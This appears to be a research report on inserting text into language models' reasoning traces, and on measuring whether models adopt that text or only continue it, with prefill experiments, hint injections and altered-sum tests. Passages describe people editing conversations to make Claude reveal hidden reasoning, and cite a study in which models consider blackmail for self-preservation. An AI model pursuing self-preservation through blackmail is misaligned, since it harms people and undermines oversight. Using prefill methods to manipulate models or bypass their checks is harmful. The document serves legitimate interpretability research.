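# Adopting or merely continuing: how to tell what a language model does with reasoning inserted into its own thinking

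## How text is inserted into a model's reasoning

A large language model generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and people can insert their own text into it. Researchers do this to find out whether the written reasoning influences the answer, or to place a model in a situation it would seldom reach on its own. The model continues from the inserted text, but it may either adopt that text as its own conclusion or only extend it as it would any other text. An observer cannot easily tell which from the output.

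### One stream of tokens

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. Repeating this step hundreds or thousands of times produces a whole reply.

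A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens called role tags mark where each message starts and whose it is. *Chat Completions API*, a reference page for programmers from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists the usual roles: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "tool" for results from tools such as web search. Developers train their models on conversations in this format, so a model is likely to write a reply after the tag that opens an assistant turn.

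A reasoning model divides its own turn into a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and an answer. It writes the trace first, between an opening and a closing thinking tag. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes Claude using the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop approaches that fail. The trace is output like any other, and the answer can draw on it because the trace is already in the sequence when the model writes the answer.

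### Prefilling

Prefilling means writing the opening of the model's own turn, which the model must then continue. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives an example that involves no reasoning. The user asks for the Greek name for the sun and offers three lettered options. The programmer then adds an unfinished assistant message, "The best answer is (", and the model's output starts directly after the bracket, where a letter is almost the only sensible continuation.

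Prefilling a trace works the same way. The researcher writes the user's question with its role tag, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the opening thinking tag. The inserted text follows, where the model's first thought would normally go, often stopping mid-sentence and with no closing tag after it. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the whole sequence, and sampling proceeds as usual. The model finishes any incomplete sentence, reasons further, writes the closing tag and answers.

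If the researcher also supplies the closing tag, the model goes straight to the answer without reasoning further. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, used both arrangements. In some runs they gave the model a completed trace, and in others they gave it only the first half of one and had it finish the rest. The choice matters because a model that still has reasoning to write can object to the inserted words or correct them.

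No tag within the assistant's turn shows who wrote each word. Whether the model samples a token or a researcher inserts the same token after the same text, the calculation that follows is identical apart from small rounding differences. So if a model treats inserted text differently from its own, the reason must be in the sequence itself. For instance, the text may be something the model was unlikely to write at that point, it may conflict with an earlier message, or an instruction may have warned of tampering.

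### What the inserted text can be

The simplest insertion is a stated decision, such as "I'll go with the second option". The model can then do little except report the decision or reverse it. An altered calculation step is subtler. The researcher takes a trace that correctly gives 17 × 6 as 102, changes the result to 112 and lets the model continue. The model then either carries the error through to its answer or corrects it along the way.

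A longer insertion may come from another run of the same model or from a different model. Napa and colleagues replaced whole traces with ones that a different model, chosen at random, had written on the same problem. Something similar happens in commercial use. When a conversation moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets the newer model read the older model's reasoning from earlier turns to preserve continuity.

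Unlike all of these, a short reminder of a rule ("I should check whether this request is allowed") does not contain an answer. It steers the reasoning but leaves the model to reach the conclusion itself, which is why developers might use such reminders to keep a model following its rules.

Researchers can also change a trace without adding any new idea to it. Besides replacing the whole trace, Napa and colleagues inserted a single irrelevant step, removed one step, cut off the last half, reworded one step and reworded everything. Targeted edits help separate the effects of style and content. Rewording a trace changes its style but keeps its content, and changing one figure in a sum does the opposite. An experimenter who only pastes in another model's reasoning changes both at once, and so can't tell which one the target model reacted to.

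### On-policy text, resampling, probes and steering

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over next tokens. Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if the model would not have. The difference is one of degree, because a model gives almost any string at least a tiny probability.

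Inserted text can be on-policy. For example, a passage copied from the model's own earlier run on the same question is the sort of text the model writes there. A trace from another model may be off-policy in its wording but still lead to the conclusion the target model would have reached.

Because sampling is random, researchers can learn little from a single run. Resampling means generating the rest of the trace many times from a chosen point and counting how the runs end. Suppose 95 of 100 continuations from just before a sentence end in the answer "indie games", compared with 40 of 100 from just after it. Including the sentence lowered the rate of that answer by 55 percentage points, subject to sampling error.

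Two other methods use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as which of two answers the model is about to give. Researchers train it on runs where they already know that property. Steering changes the activations while the model is running, often by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, to see what the behaviour depends on. Researchers try steering as well mainly because a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information.

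### Which models allow it

Inserting text is easy with open-weight models. The developer has published the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and decide what its token sequence contains. Probes and steering need the same access. Napa and colleagues worked with four such models: GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking.

Most users reach a model through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer decides whether users can insert reasoning. DeepSeek allows it as a test feature. The programmer marks the last assistant message as a prefix and puts the supplied reasoning in a separate field, and the model continues its chain of thought from there. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full trace of its open-weight models,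 but adds that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API does not show reasoning tokens, so an outside researcher has no original trace to alter.

Anthropic has restricted prefilling in stages. On Claude models before version 4.6, a developer can prefill the visible reply, but only with thinking switched off. Claude 4.6 and later models reject every prefilled final turn with an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that this still applies to those two models. Anthropic allows one exception, when a model declines a request partway through its reply. A developer can then pass the partial text to a substitute model, which continues it.

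Users also cannot edit the reasoning that comes back. The readable version of Claude's thinking is a summary written by a different model. The full trace is encrypted, and when it is sent back, Anthropic checks that Claude generated it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check, introduced in August 2026 for its newest models. If someone has changed the messages, tools or system prompt that came before a block of reasoning, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the block dropped. The check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened on or after August 31 on four other models. It is meant to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output without permission, because people had edited earlier parts of conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning. The check also prevents outsiders from running experiments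 on inserted text with these models, though that was not its purpose.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a substitute method on some closed models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They turned off the model's own reasoning and began its visible reply with an opening thinking tag, followed by the text they wanted to insert. The model then continued what looked like a reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues concede that visible tags are not equivalent to a native hidden trace. Models have learned to address the user in the visible reply, so they may well treat an argument there differently from one in their hidden reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence of how a model handles words in its own turn, but weaker evidence about its hidden reasoning. The method also requires prefilling the reply, so it doesn't work on Claude 4.6 or later models. On those models, a researcher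 can still invent a complete earlier reply and follow it with a new user message, but that inserts nothing into the reasoning.

Because of these limits, Napa and colleagues could not study the proprietary frontier models, which they suspect would be the best at detecting changes to their own reasoning.

### A model that prefers indie games

This report uses one simple example from Wang and colleagues throughout. Someone asks Claude Opus 4.5, "If you had to choose, indie games or blockbuster games?" The model picks indie games, which small independent studios make. Here, saying that the model "prefers" indie games means only that it makes the same choice across seven different wordings of the question. The experiment does not depend on whether anything in the model resembles a liking.

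The researchers then ask the question again and insert a trace with reasoning for the opposite side. The trace is about the scale and polish of blockbuster titles, and the voice acting and motion capture that their budgets pay for. It stops mid-sentence, and the model has to continue from there.

The subject is deliberately trivial. If the inserted text announced a plan to take over the world and the model refused to continue, it might be refusing because the content was harmful, whether or not it treated the words as its own. Political opinions raise a similar problem, because developers train their models to present a certain character on such topics. So Wang and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write 3,000 harmless either-or questions, and had 1,527 left after removing duplicates. For each model they studied, they kept only the questions on which it made the same choice across all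 seven wordings.

The researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, guess which option each trace favoured from the inserted text alone. They dropped the items it got wrong, because a vague trace would prove nothing if the model being tested ignored it. They also made traces that argue for indie games, which that model would choose anyway. Comparing these with the traces that argue against its usual choice helps to separate the effect of a contrary conclusion from the effect of having any inserted text in the turn.

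Opus 4.5 does not accept inserted text in its native reasoning, so the trace was placed in the visible reply, after the substitute tag. Across the question set, the model moved away from the inserted position in about half of these runs. Anthropic plans to retire the model on January 22, 2027, after which outsiders will be unable to repeat the experiment on it.

When the model does not move away from the inserted argument, its next sentence may not show whether it has adopted the argument or is merely continuing it. For example, the inserted text might stop after "and with budgets like these", and the model might go on to write that blockbusters offer experiences no small studio can match. A model that the argument had won over could write this, but so could one that was only completing someone else's sentence, as it would complete a villain's speech in a novel. The final answer may be no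 more revealing, because a passage that argues for one side usually ends by choosing that side, and a program that predicts text will have learned that pattern.

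## What adopting a thought would mean

A language model's own reasoning is part of its input. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, each sampled token joins the prompt for the next one, so it is context for whatever follows, exactly like a token that a researcher typed. We therefore can't distinguish adopting inserted text from merely continuing it by whether the text enters the model's thinking or stays in its input.

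A language model keeps no private record of having chosen a token. A sentence it samples comes from its own probabilities and so tends to fit where the reasoning was already going, whereas a researcher can insert a sentence that agrees with nothing before it. The model's own thoughts don't enter its reasoning through a special channel, so adopting an inserted thought can't mean that the thought enters through one.

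### Parity with the model's own text

This suggests a parity standard, under which a model adopts inserted text to the degree that it treats the text as it treats its own sampled text with the same content. For example, the model that prefers indie games may sometimes write a sentence in favour of blockbusters while weighing the two. Parity holds if an inserted sentence making the same point affects its later reasoning about as much.

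If the inserted sentence is word for word what the model would have sampled there, parity holds automatically, since the calculation is the same. The standard matters only when the wording or the fit differs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in a scenario where models consider blackmail. They resampled from a point in the trace until the model itself produced a sentence with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt about the plan, and compared these sentences with handwritten ones and with sentences from the same model's other traces. The resampled sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged in 11.4% of cases, against 24.5% for the handwritten ones and 27.6% for the ones from other traces. So a sentence the same model wrote in another run can fit a trace as poorly as one a person wrote.

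Some insertions fail parity outright. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a method for placing hints in a model's trace. In early runs, the model either closed its reasoning at once or opened the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and went back to its own line of reasoning. The researchers then restyled each hint to read like the model's own thought, opened it with a statement that the reasoning was not finished, and blocked the closing tag and a list of pivot words for the next 200 tokens. Restyling plausibly brings a hint closer to parity. But blocking words takes away the model's usual means of objecting, so going along with a hint under those conditions is weak evidence of adoption.

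Parity also isn't sufficient, because a model's own sentences can have little effect on what it does. Macar and colleagues found, for instance, that models' own statements about self-preservation hardly affected whether they went on to blackmail. An inserted statement with equally little effect would pass the parity test, but nobody would call it a commitment. Models also write many things they don't accept, such as "suppose the answer is 12" or a summary of a view they are about to reject.

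Parity can also fail for a good reason. A model that checks an inserted figure more carefully than its own, and finds it correct, may rely on it more heavily as a result. Parity is a useful benchmark, but one also has to describe what the model does with the inserted text.

### Four levels of uptake

The weakest thing a model can do with inserted text is copy it, by repeating the words or adding more like them. For example, after "and with budgets like these" it writes a line about spectacle, but it could still choose either of the two kinds of game.

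A model can also follow the inserted text as an instruction. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought telling the model to leave out the most expected name. One version of the thought gave a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda have co-opted Einstein's name) and the other an absurd one (Einstein is human and "I hate human"). DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected name in 44% of runs with the mild reason and 26% with the absurd one. If it had been weighing the reasons, the mild one should have worked at least as well. The absurd version also gave a blunter order, with "must" in place of "should" and a closing "NO Einstein", so obedience explains the pattern better than persuasion does. The two Qwen models tested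 mostly complied with both versions.

Using the text as a premise for the task at hand requires more than copying it. In the earlier example, a researcher changes 17 × 6 = 102 to 17 × 6 = 112. If the next step is to add 8 and the model writes 120, it can't have copied that number, because 120 appears nowhere in the inserted text. Similarly, a model that reads inserted text about the voice acting in blockbuster games may conclude that they suit someone who plays for the story, which the text doesn't say.

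At the top of the scale, the model holds the content as a commitment. It uses the content in other inferences, keeps it when the wording changes, and defends or withdraws it for reasons. A model committed to blockbusters, for example, should lean towards a large studio if asked later in the conversation which studio deserves a prize. If the user objects that big budgets lead to cautious design, the model should answer the objection or accept it, but it should not change its mind just because the user asks "are you sure?" Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief* sets out the widely held view behind this requirement, that a mental state which does not respond to evidence is not a belief.

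The levels are not sharply separate. One sentence can be both an order and a reason, and a model can use a premise without repeating any of its words.

### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers' distinction between belief and acceptance helps with the upper half of this scale. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts a passive feeling of belief with an active policy of acceptance. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes Cohen's definitions. Someone who believes that p is disposed to feel that p is true when the question comes up. Accepting that p is "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", which means including p among one's premises whether or not one feels it to be true.

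Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, describes a lawyer who accepts in court that her client is innocent, although the evidence has led her to believe otherwise. She need not accept it over brunch with friends. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, made this dependence on context central to his account of acceptance. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and he distinguishes such acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence.

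The best reason to use the distinction here is that it recognizes using a thought as a premise as a legitimate category. A model might reason from the merits of blockbuster games throughout one reply and choose indie games in the next conversation. That would be no stranger than what the lawyer does, and it would still be more than copying.

Inserted text often states a decision, which is more like a plan. Bratman (1999) describes how prior plans shape later reasoning. Plans are usually partial, so the agent has to fill in the details. They also have to be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, which rules out some options. A model that has accepted "I'll go with the second option" should therefore work out the details of that option and drop alternatives that conflict with it.

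An obvious objection is that Cohen's distinction depends on feeling and on choice. Nobody has an agreed way to check whether a model feels a sentence to be true, and it is unclear what it would be for a model to accept a premise at will. Alston's analysis supplies a partial reply. He lists six tendencies that go with believing something:

- affirming it when asked
- feeling it to be so
- believing what seems to follow from it
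- using it as a premise
- being surprised to learn that it is false
- acting accordingly

All of these except the feeling are also part of acceptance, though someone who accepts a thought accepts, rather than believes, what follows from it. Several have counterparts that researchers can test in a model without settling anything about its inner life.

One problem with this reply is that Cohen reserves premise use for acceptance, while Alston counts it as part of belief too. If Alston is right, premise use alone cannot show whether a model believes a thought or only accepts it. Soter's account offers a better way to tell them apart. Belief responds to evidence and normally holds across contexts, whereas people can accept something for practical reasons and in only one setting. An experimenter could look for these differences by varying the evidence and the setting.

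Even the top of the scale need not be belief. Alston imagines a philosopher who has doubts about libertarian free will (roughly, the view that people have free choices which prior causes do not determine). She still announces it as her position, defends it and draws consequences from it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) mentions scientists who accept Newtonian mechanics as a useful approximation without believing it is true. "Commitment" is a better word than "belief" for what the scale measures because it covers these cases.

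### Standards for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a pattern of activations inside a model as belief-like, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the pattern correctly marks truths and falsehoods on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. Coherence means that the marks are logically consistent and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence. Uniformity means that the same pattern works across subjects, such as city locations and the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model draws on the pattern to work out what to write, as a person would draw on a belief.

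Coherence and use resemble two of the marks of commitment, surviving rewording and guiding inference. They also guard against trusting a probe that works only on some phrasings. Earlier researchers had trained probes that seemed to detect what a model believed, with accuracy above 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe that seems to show a model coming to favor blockbusters could have the same flaw, and researchers could miss it if they tested only one phrasing.

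The criteria need changes before they can apply to inserted text. Accuracy applies to the altered sum but not to a choice between kinds of game, which has no settled answer to check against. A bigger problem is that the criteria describe a model at a single moment, while adoption is a change that has to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time as an open question, though they suggest it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to be stable within a single run. For adoption, one would want the model to keep the content as the trace grows longer, but to abandon it when a good reason to do so appears.

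A purely behavioural test doesn't require access to a model's activations, so it also works on closed models. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or something similar, when asked directly. But a model could pass this test by merely copying the inserted text. To test for the upper levels, it would need to include related questions and new wording.

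### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that there is a literal belief to look for. On their account, a chat model produces what a character who fits the conversation so far would say. Many characters fit at any moment, and each new piece of text rules some of them out. They call this "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. On this view, an inserted speech in favor of blockbusters makes a blockbuster enthusiast a more likely character, and there is no further fact about whether the model itself believes the speech.

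Their best example is the game of 20 questions. A person tells a chat model to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so it had not settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) presents a reduced version of the game as a web application so that students can see that the model has no object in mind.

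Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that this is easy to overcome, for instance by letting the model record an object in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace can serve as that monologue. Once it contains "my object is a piano", the model can give later answers that fit a piano, and regenerated endings should mostly name one. A researcher could change "piano" to "anchor" before the first question and check whether the answers and endings then fit an anchor. If they do, the inserted word functions as a commitment in this game, whether or not there is a player behind it.

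So we can accept the role-play account and still use the scale, because a character who merely repeats a line behaves differently from one who argues for it. Shanahan and colleagues draw similar distinctions. They write that a model that is making things up gives widely varying replies when someone regenerates them, while one that asserts a falsehood "in good faith" keeps giving much the same reply. They add that a model playing a deceiver is liable to reveal the deception when asked the same question in different contexts.

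Researchers still disagree about whether there is a further fact about what the model believes. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that because models can answer that Paris is the capital of France, we naturally take them to know it, and that to know something is to believe it. Shanahan and colleagues use the same example but say the model answers "Paris" because that is the best way to stay in character as a knowledgeable assistant. In a related argument, Shanahan claims that a bare model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was trained to do does not settle how it does it. Their example is humans, who are partly products of a process that maximises reproductive fitness but still track the truth in some domains.

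The answer "Paris" fits both accounts, and probes may not distinguish them either, because what they read may also change with the role. In their role-play account, Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned through reinforcement learning. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how such training affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. The reasoning models in these experiments have had further training, so the claim that there is no further fact about them is weaker than it would be for a base model. The measures below cannot settle whether that claim is true.

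### Three quantities

The measures can estimate more modest things. Let x be the prompt, r the inserted text and a an answer, such as "blockbuster games". The change in answer is

C = P(a | x, r) − P(a | x).

Each probability averages over all the reasoning the model might write before it answers, so researchers estimate it by sampling many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of C can be as large as 7 percentage points. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 left out the expected name in 0.3% of runs without an inserted thought and 73.6% of runs with the absurd thought inserted, so C was 73.3 points.

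When there are several possible answers, one can compare whole distributions over them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) defines the importance of a sentence S as KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)], where A is the answer when S is in the trace, and A′ is the answer when the model writes a replacement sentence T at that point and continues. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The condition T ≉ S keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from S, since a rerun that repeats S's meaning reveals little. Unlike C, this measure has no sign, so it can show that a sentence mattered but not which answer it favoured.

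The speaker difference compares the same words in two places:

D = P(a | x, r as the model's own reasoning) − P(a | x, r from another speaker).

A positive D means that the words influence the model more when they are in its own turn. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues compare how the model talks about a hint placed in the user's message or in the trace, but not how often it follows the hint. The model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded when the hint to leave him out was in the user's message, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when the hint was in the trace. Hao and colleagues call the latter internalization, which is too strong a word for this evidence because their hints are already in the first person, and a model that was only copying them would also write "I".

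D is hard to interpret without C, because D is near zero both when the reasons influence the model wherever they appear and when they have no influence anywhere.

The remainder is what is left of the effect when r is gone but the reasoning that followed it stays. Call that later reasoning t. Then

R = P(a | x, t) − P(a | x),

averaged over many samples of t, all of which the model wrote with r in place. Macar and colleagues did something similar with hints in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They took traces that the model had written with the hint present but that never mentioned it, cut them off after each sentence in turn, and moved each portion to the same question without the hint. From every cut they generated 100 endings. The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted portion grew, usually gradually, so the hint's influence had spread through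 the reasoning. For r the main risk is that t simply repeats it. If the model's next sentence is "So blockbusters win", deleting r removes very little, and a careful experimenter would take out such restatements first.

Suppose a model chooses blockbusters in 2 of 100 runs without r and in 52 with it. It does so in 30 runs when the user makes the same argument, and in 40 when r is removed but the later reasoning stays. Then C is 50 points, D is 22 and R is 38. The argument affects the choice whoever makes it, but more so in the model's own turn, and much of its effect has passed into the later reasoning. If restatements of r don't account for the effect that remains after r is removed, that suggests the model used r as a premise. Showing a commitment would require related questions and objections. To test parity, the researcher would repeat the measurements with a sentence of the same content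 that the model had sampled itself at that point.

The table shows roughly what each level predicts. The row on explanations assumes the model reports its reasons accurately, but it may not. Detection is only loosely related to these levels, because a model can detect that a sentence was inserted and still reason from it.

| Measure | Copying | Obeying | Premise for this task | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
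| Change in answer (C) | Small, unless r ends by naming the answer | Large if r gives an order, small if it gives only reasons | Large even if r never names the answer | Large, also on related questions and after rewording |
| Speaker difference (D) | Positive if r names the answer: a model continues its own turn but replies to a user | Near zero or negative, since users and system prompts carry authority | Near zero if the reasons persuade from any speaker | Near zero once the model has weighed the reasons |
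| Remainder (R) | Near zero without restatements of r | Near zero unless later text restates the order | A large part of C | Most of C, with new supporting reasons in t |
| Later explanation | Echoes r or leaves it out | Cites an instruction | Cites r's content as a reason for this answer | Defends the content, or withdraws it for a stated reason |
| Detection | No clear prediction | May name someone else as the source of the order | No clear prediction | Possible without loss of commitment |
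| Probes and steering | Probe tracks r's wording | Probe tracks the required answer | Steering the content of r changes later steps | The same content also affects related questions |

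## Changes in the final answer

Most experiments on inserted text check whether the final answer changes. The researcher asks a question many times without inserting anything and records how often the model gives each answer. The researcher then inserts the text, lets the model continue from it, and samples the same number of runs. The follow rate is the share of runs with the inserted text whose answer agrees with it. The change in answer, C, is the follow rate minus the share of runs without the text that gave the same answer.

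The result depends partly on whether the model is allowed to keep reasoning after the insertion, which gives it a chance to reject the text. It also depends on whether the researcher counts every change of answer or only changes towards the answer the text supports. Counting every change inflates the result, because sampling alone makes some answers differ between runs.

### The added-mistake test

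Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an early form of this measure, before reasoning models were in general use. They gave a chat model multiple-choice questions from eight tests and prompted it with "Let's think step by step", so its reasoning, about four sentences long on average, appeared in the visible reply. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake. The chat model then wrote new reasoning from that point on and chose an answer.

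In one of their examples, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%.

The 6% is a sign that the model used the mistake as a premise, because that figure was not in the altered sentence. The final answer is weaker evidence. The researchers asked for the most likely answer only after the regenerated reasoning had ended with the choice of 4.67%, so the model could have copied the letter.

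The effect of a mistake varied greatly between tests. The answer changed in roughly 52% of runs on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and in 7% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, averaged over the places where the mistake could go. Written reasoning raised the model's score on AQuA from 28% to 43%, while on ARC Easy the model scored 96% with or without it. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it. If so, a low rate of change may show only that the questions were easy for the model.

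The 52% probably overstates the effect of the mistakes themselves. Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer, and a model that gets fewer than half the questions right will often change its answer when it writes its reasoning again. On the other hand, they found the mistakes plausible at least 80% of the time, so in some runs the altered sentence may not have been a usable mistake.

### Leaving out the expected name

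A later experiment avoided the problem of unstable answers. Hao and colleagues, whose Einstein example appeared above, wrote 50 requests of the form "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". The requests covered people, companies, works of art and consumer goods, and the researchers kept only requests for which one item appeared in nearly every list. They avoided words such as "largest", which would have given the lists a factually correct order. No fact requires Einstein to be on the list, so the model can leave him out without making a factual error.

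They ran each request 300 times on each of three models: 100 times without an inserted thought, 100 times with a "plausible" hint and 100 times with an "extreme" one. That makes 45,000 runs in total. The plausible hints contained mild reasons, and the extreme hints contained absurd ones. The model could continue reasoning after the hint before it wrote its list. The table shows how often the list still contained the expected item.

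| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The drops range from 56.1 to 92.7 percentage points. The paper's text gives a range of 73 to 92, which leaves out DeepSeek-R1's result with plausible hints. With a baseline this close to 100%, chance cannot explain drops this large.

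DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. With extreme hints, its average drop was 73.3 points but its median drop was 87.7. On most requests it nearly always left out the item, but a minority on which it often kept the item pulled the average down. The published medians for Qwen3-8B are inconsistent with the table. They put its median drop with plausible hints at 58.3 points, which would mean an average not much above 80, but the table implies an average of 85.7. The expected item still became less common on every request in that comparison, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

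The form of the answer also affects the measured follow rate. Hao and colleagues repeated the test with ten requests at each of three list lengths. Extreme hints lowered the share of lists containing the expected item by 78 percentage points for lists of three, 86 for lists of five and 70 for lists of eight. Plausible hints lowered it by 56, 63 and 48 points. A list of eight has more room for the item to appear despite the hint, so follow rates can differ even when the model treats the hint the same way.

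Obedience explains these results better than copying alone. Every hint begins with an instruction to avoid an item, and the order to leave out Lincoln also worked on DeepSeek-R1 when it was in the user's message. A model that merely repeated words from its trace would be more likely to write "Einstein", not less, because the hints contain the item to leave out but not its replacement. Hao and colleagues did not test an order without a reason or a reason without an order, so their follow rates cannot show how much the reasons contributed.

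### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

Transplanting reasoning between decisions removes the explicit order. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and then moved left, right, up or down.

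The researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached the opening of the reasoning from another, in which the model had moved in a different direction. They made 396 of these mismatched pairs, using about 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning, and 396 matching pairs as controls. They then added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer and measured the probability of each direction.

In mismatched pairs, the model favoured the direction that fit the transplanted reasoning at all three lengths. It gave that direction an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the direction that fit the prompt. The grid in the prompt still had some influence. When the transplant covered 90% of a trace, the model's top choice agreed with the reasoning in 98.5% of matching pairs but only 68.9% of mismatched ones.

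A 90% transplant usually mentions possible moves, so the model may be copying a conclusion. The 10% transplants are potentially more interesting because, in ordinary runs, the model spent most of its early reasoning describing the grid and typically first mentioned a candidate move about 30% of the way through. An early transplant may therefore give the model a false position, which it uses as a premise to work out the move that would be right there.

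One reason to be careful with this reading is that, in ordinary runs, the direction the model eventually chose had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of its reasoning. It is odd that an equally short opening has a stronger effect when attached to the wrong prompt. The choice of pairs may explain some of this, because the model often favours moving right before it starts reasoning.

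Okcu and colleagues also added an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning. The instruction changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases, so the model does not simply follow the latest instruction in its trace. But the model had to answer immediately, so it could not work out a new move. The experiment shows how strongly the transplanted text affects the next few tokens. It does not show whether the model would have detected the mismatch if it had kept reasoning.

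In a second experiment, the researchers inserted one sentence at each of 240 points in the model's own traces. The sentence called for another look at the grid and then declared that the correct move was the direction the model ranked second at that point. The researchers excluded cases in which the model had eventually moved in that direction. The forced answer always switched to the named direction when the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at the insertion point, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

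A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no direction, changed the answer in 9.6% of cases. The switch therefore depends on the sentence's content, and the model's earlier reasoning partly protects its answer. But the inserted sentence that does name a direction gives no argument for it and comes just before the model has to name one, so a model that copied the most recent conclusion would behave in much the same way. A useful further control would be a sentence that mentions the direction without recommending it.

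### A wrong total after correct steps

Copying is easiest to see when the steps and the conclusion disagree. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning about long sums and changed one or more digits of the result, but left the steps unchanged. They then asked models the same question and included the altered reasoning in the user's message, after the words "Below is your previous thought". The experiment is therefore evidence about reasoning presented as the model's own, not about text in its native trace.

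In one case the correct product was 159,973,388,714,262 and the altered one was 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication and got every running total right until the last. There it had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, but it wrote the altered product instead of the correct sum. Since the calculation did not lead to that number, it most likely came from the pasted result.

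Cui and colleagues score this effect in a way that is easy to misread. If T is the number of altered digits and F is the number that reappear in the model's answer, the score is

r = T / (2T − F).

With one altered digit, r is 1 when the model follows the alteration and 0.5 when it gives the correct digit. An average of 0.5 therefore means no effect, not an effect half the time. (They also give a score of 2 to answers that are more badly confused.)

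On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1.00, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67 and its o3-mini 0.50. Telling the models to ignore the earlier thinking because it was wrong made no difference to Kimi or Doubao, although obeying that instruction would have produced the opposite result. Models also resisted larger alterations better, often because the supplied total differed enough from their own for them to notice.

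Even here, copying the last number does not fully explain the results. On addition problems, removing the passages of self-reflection from the pasted reasoning lowered the average score from 0.875 to 0.5, even though the reasoning still contained the wrong total. Those passages apparently made the number more credible, or at least made the model more likely to repeat it.

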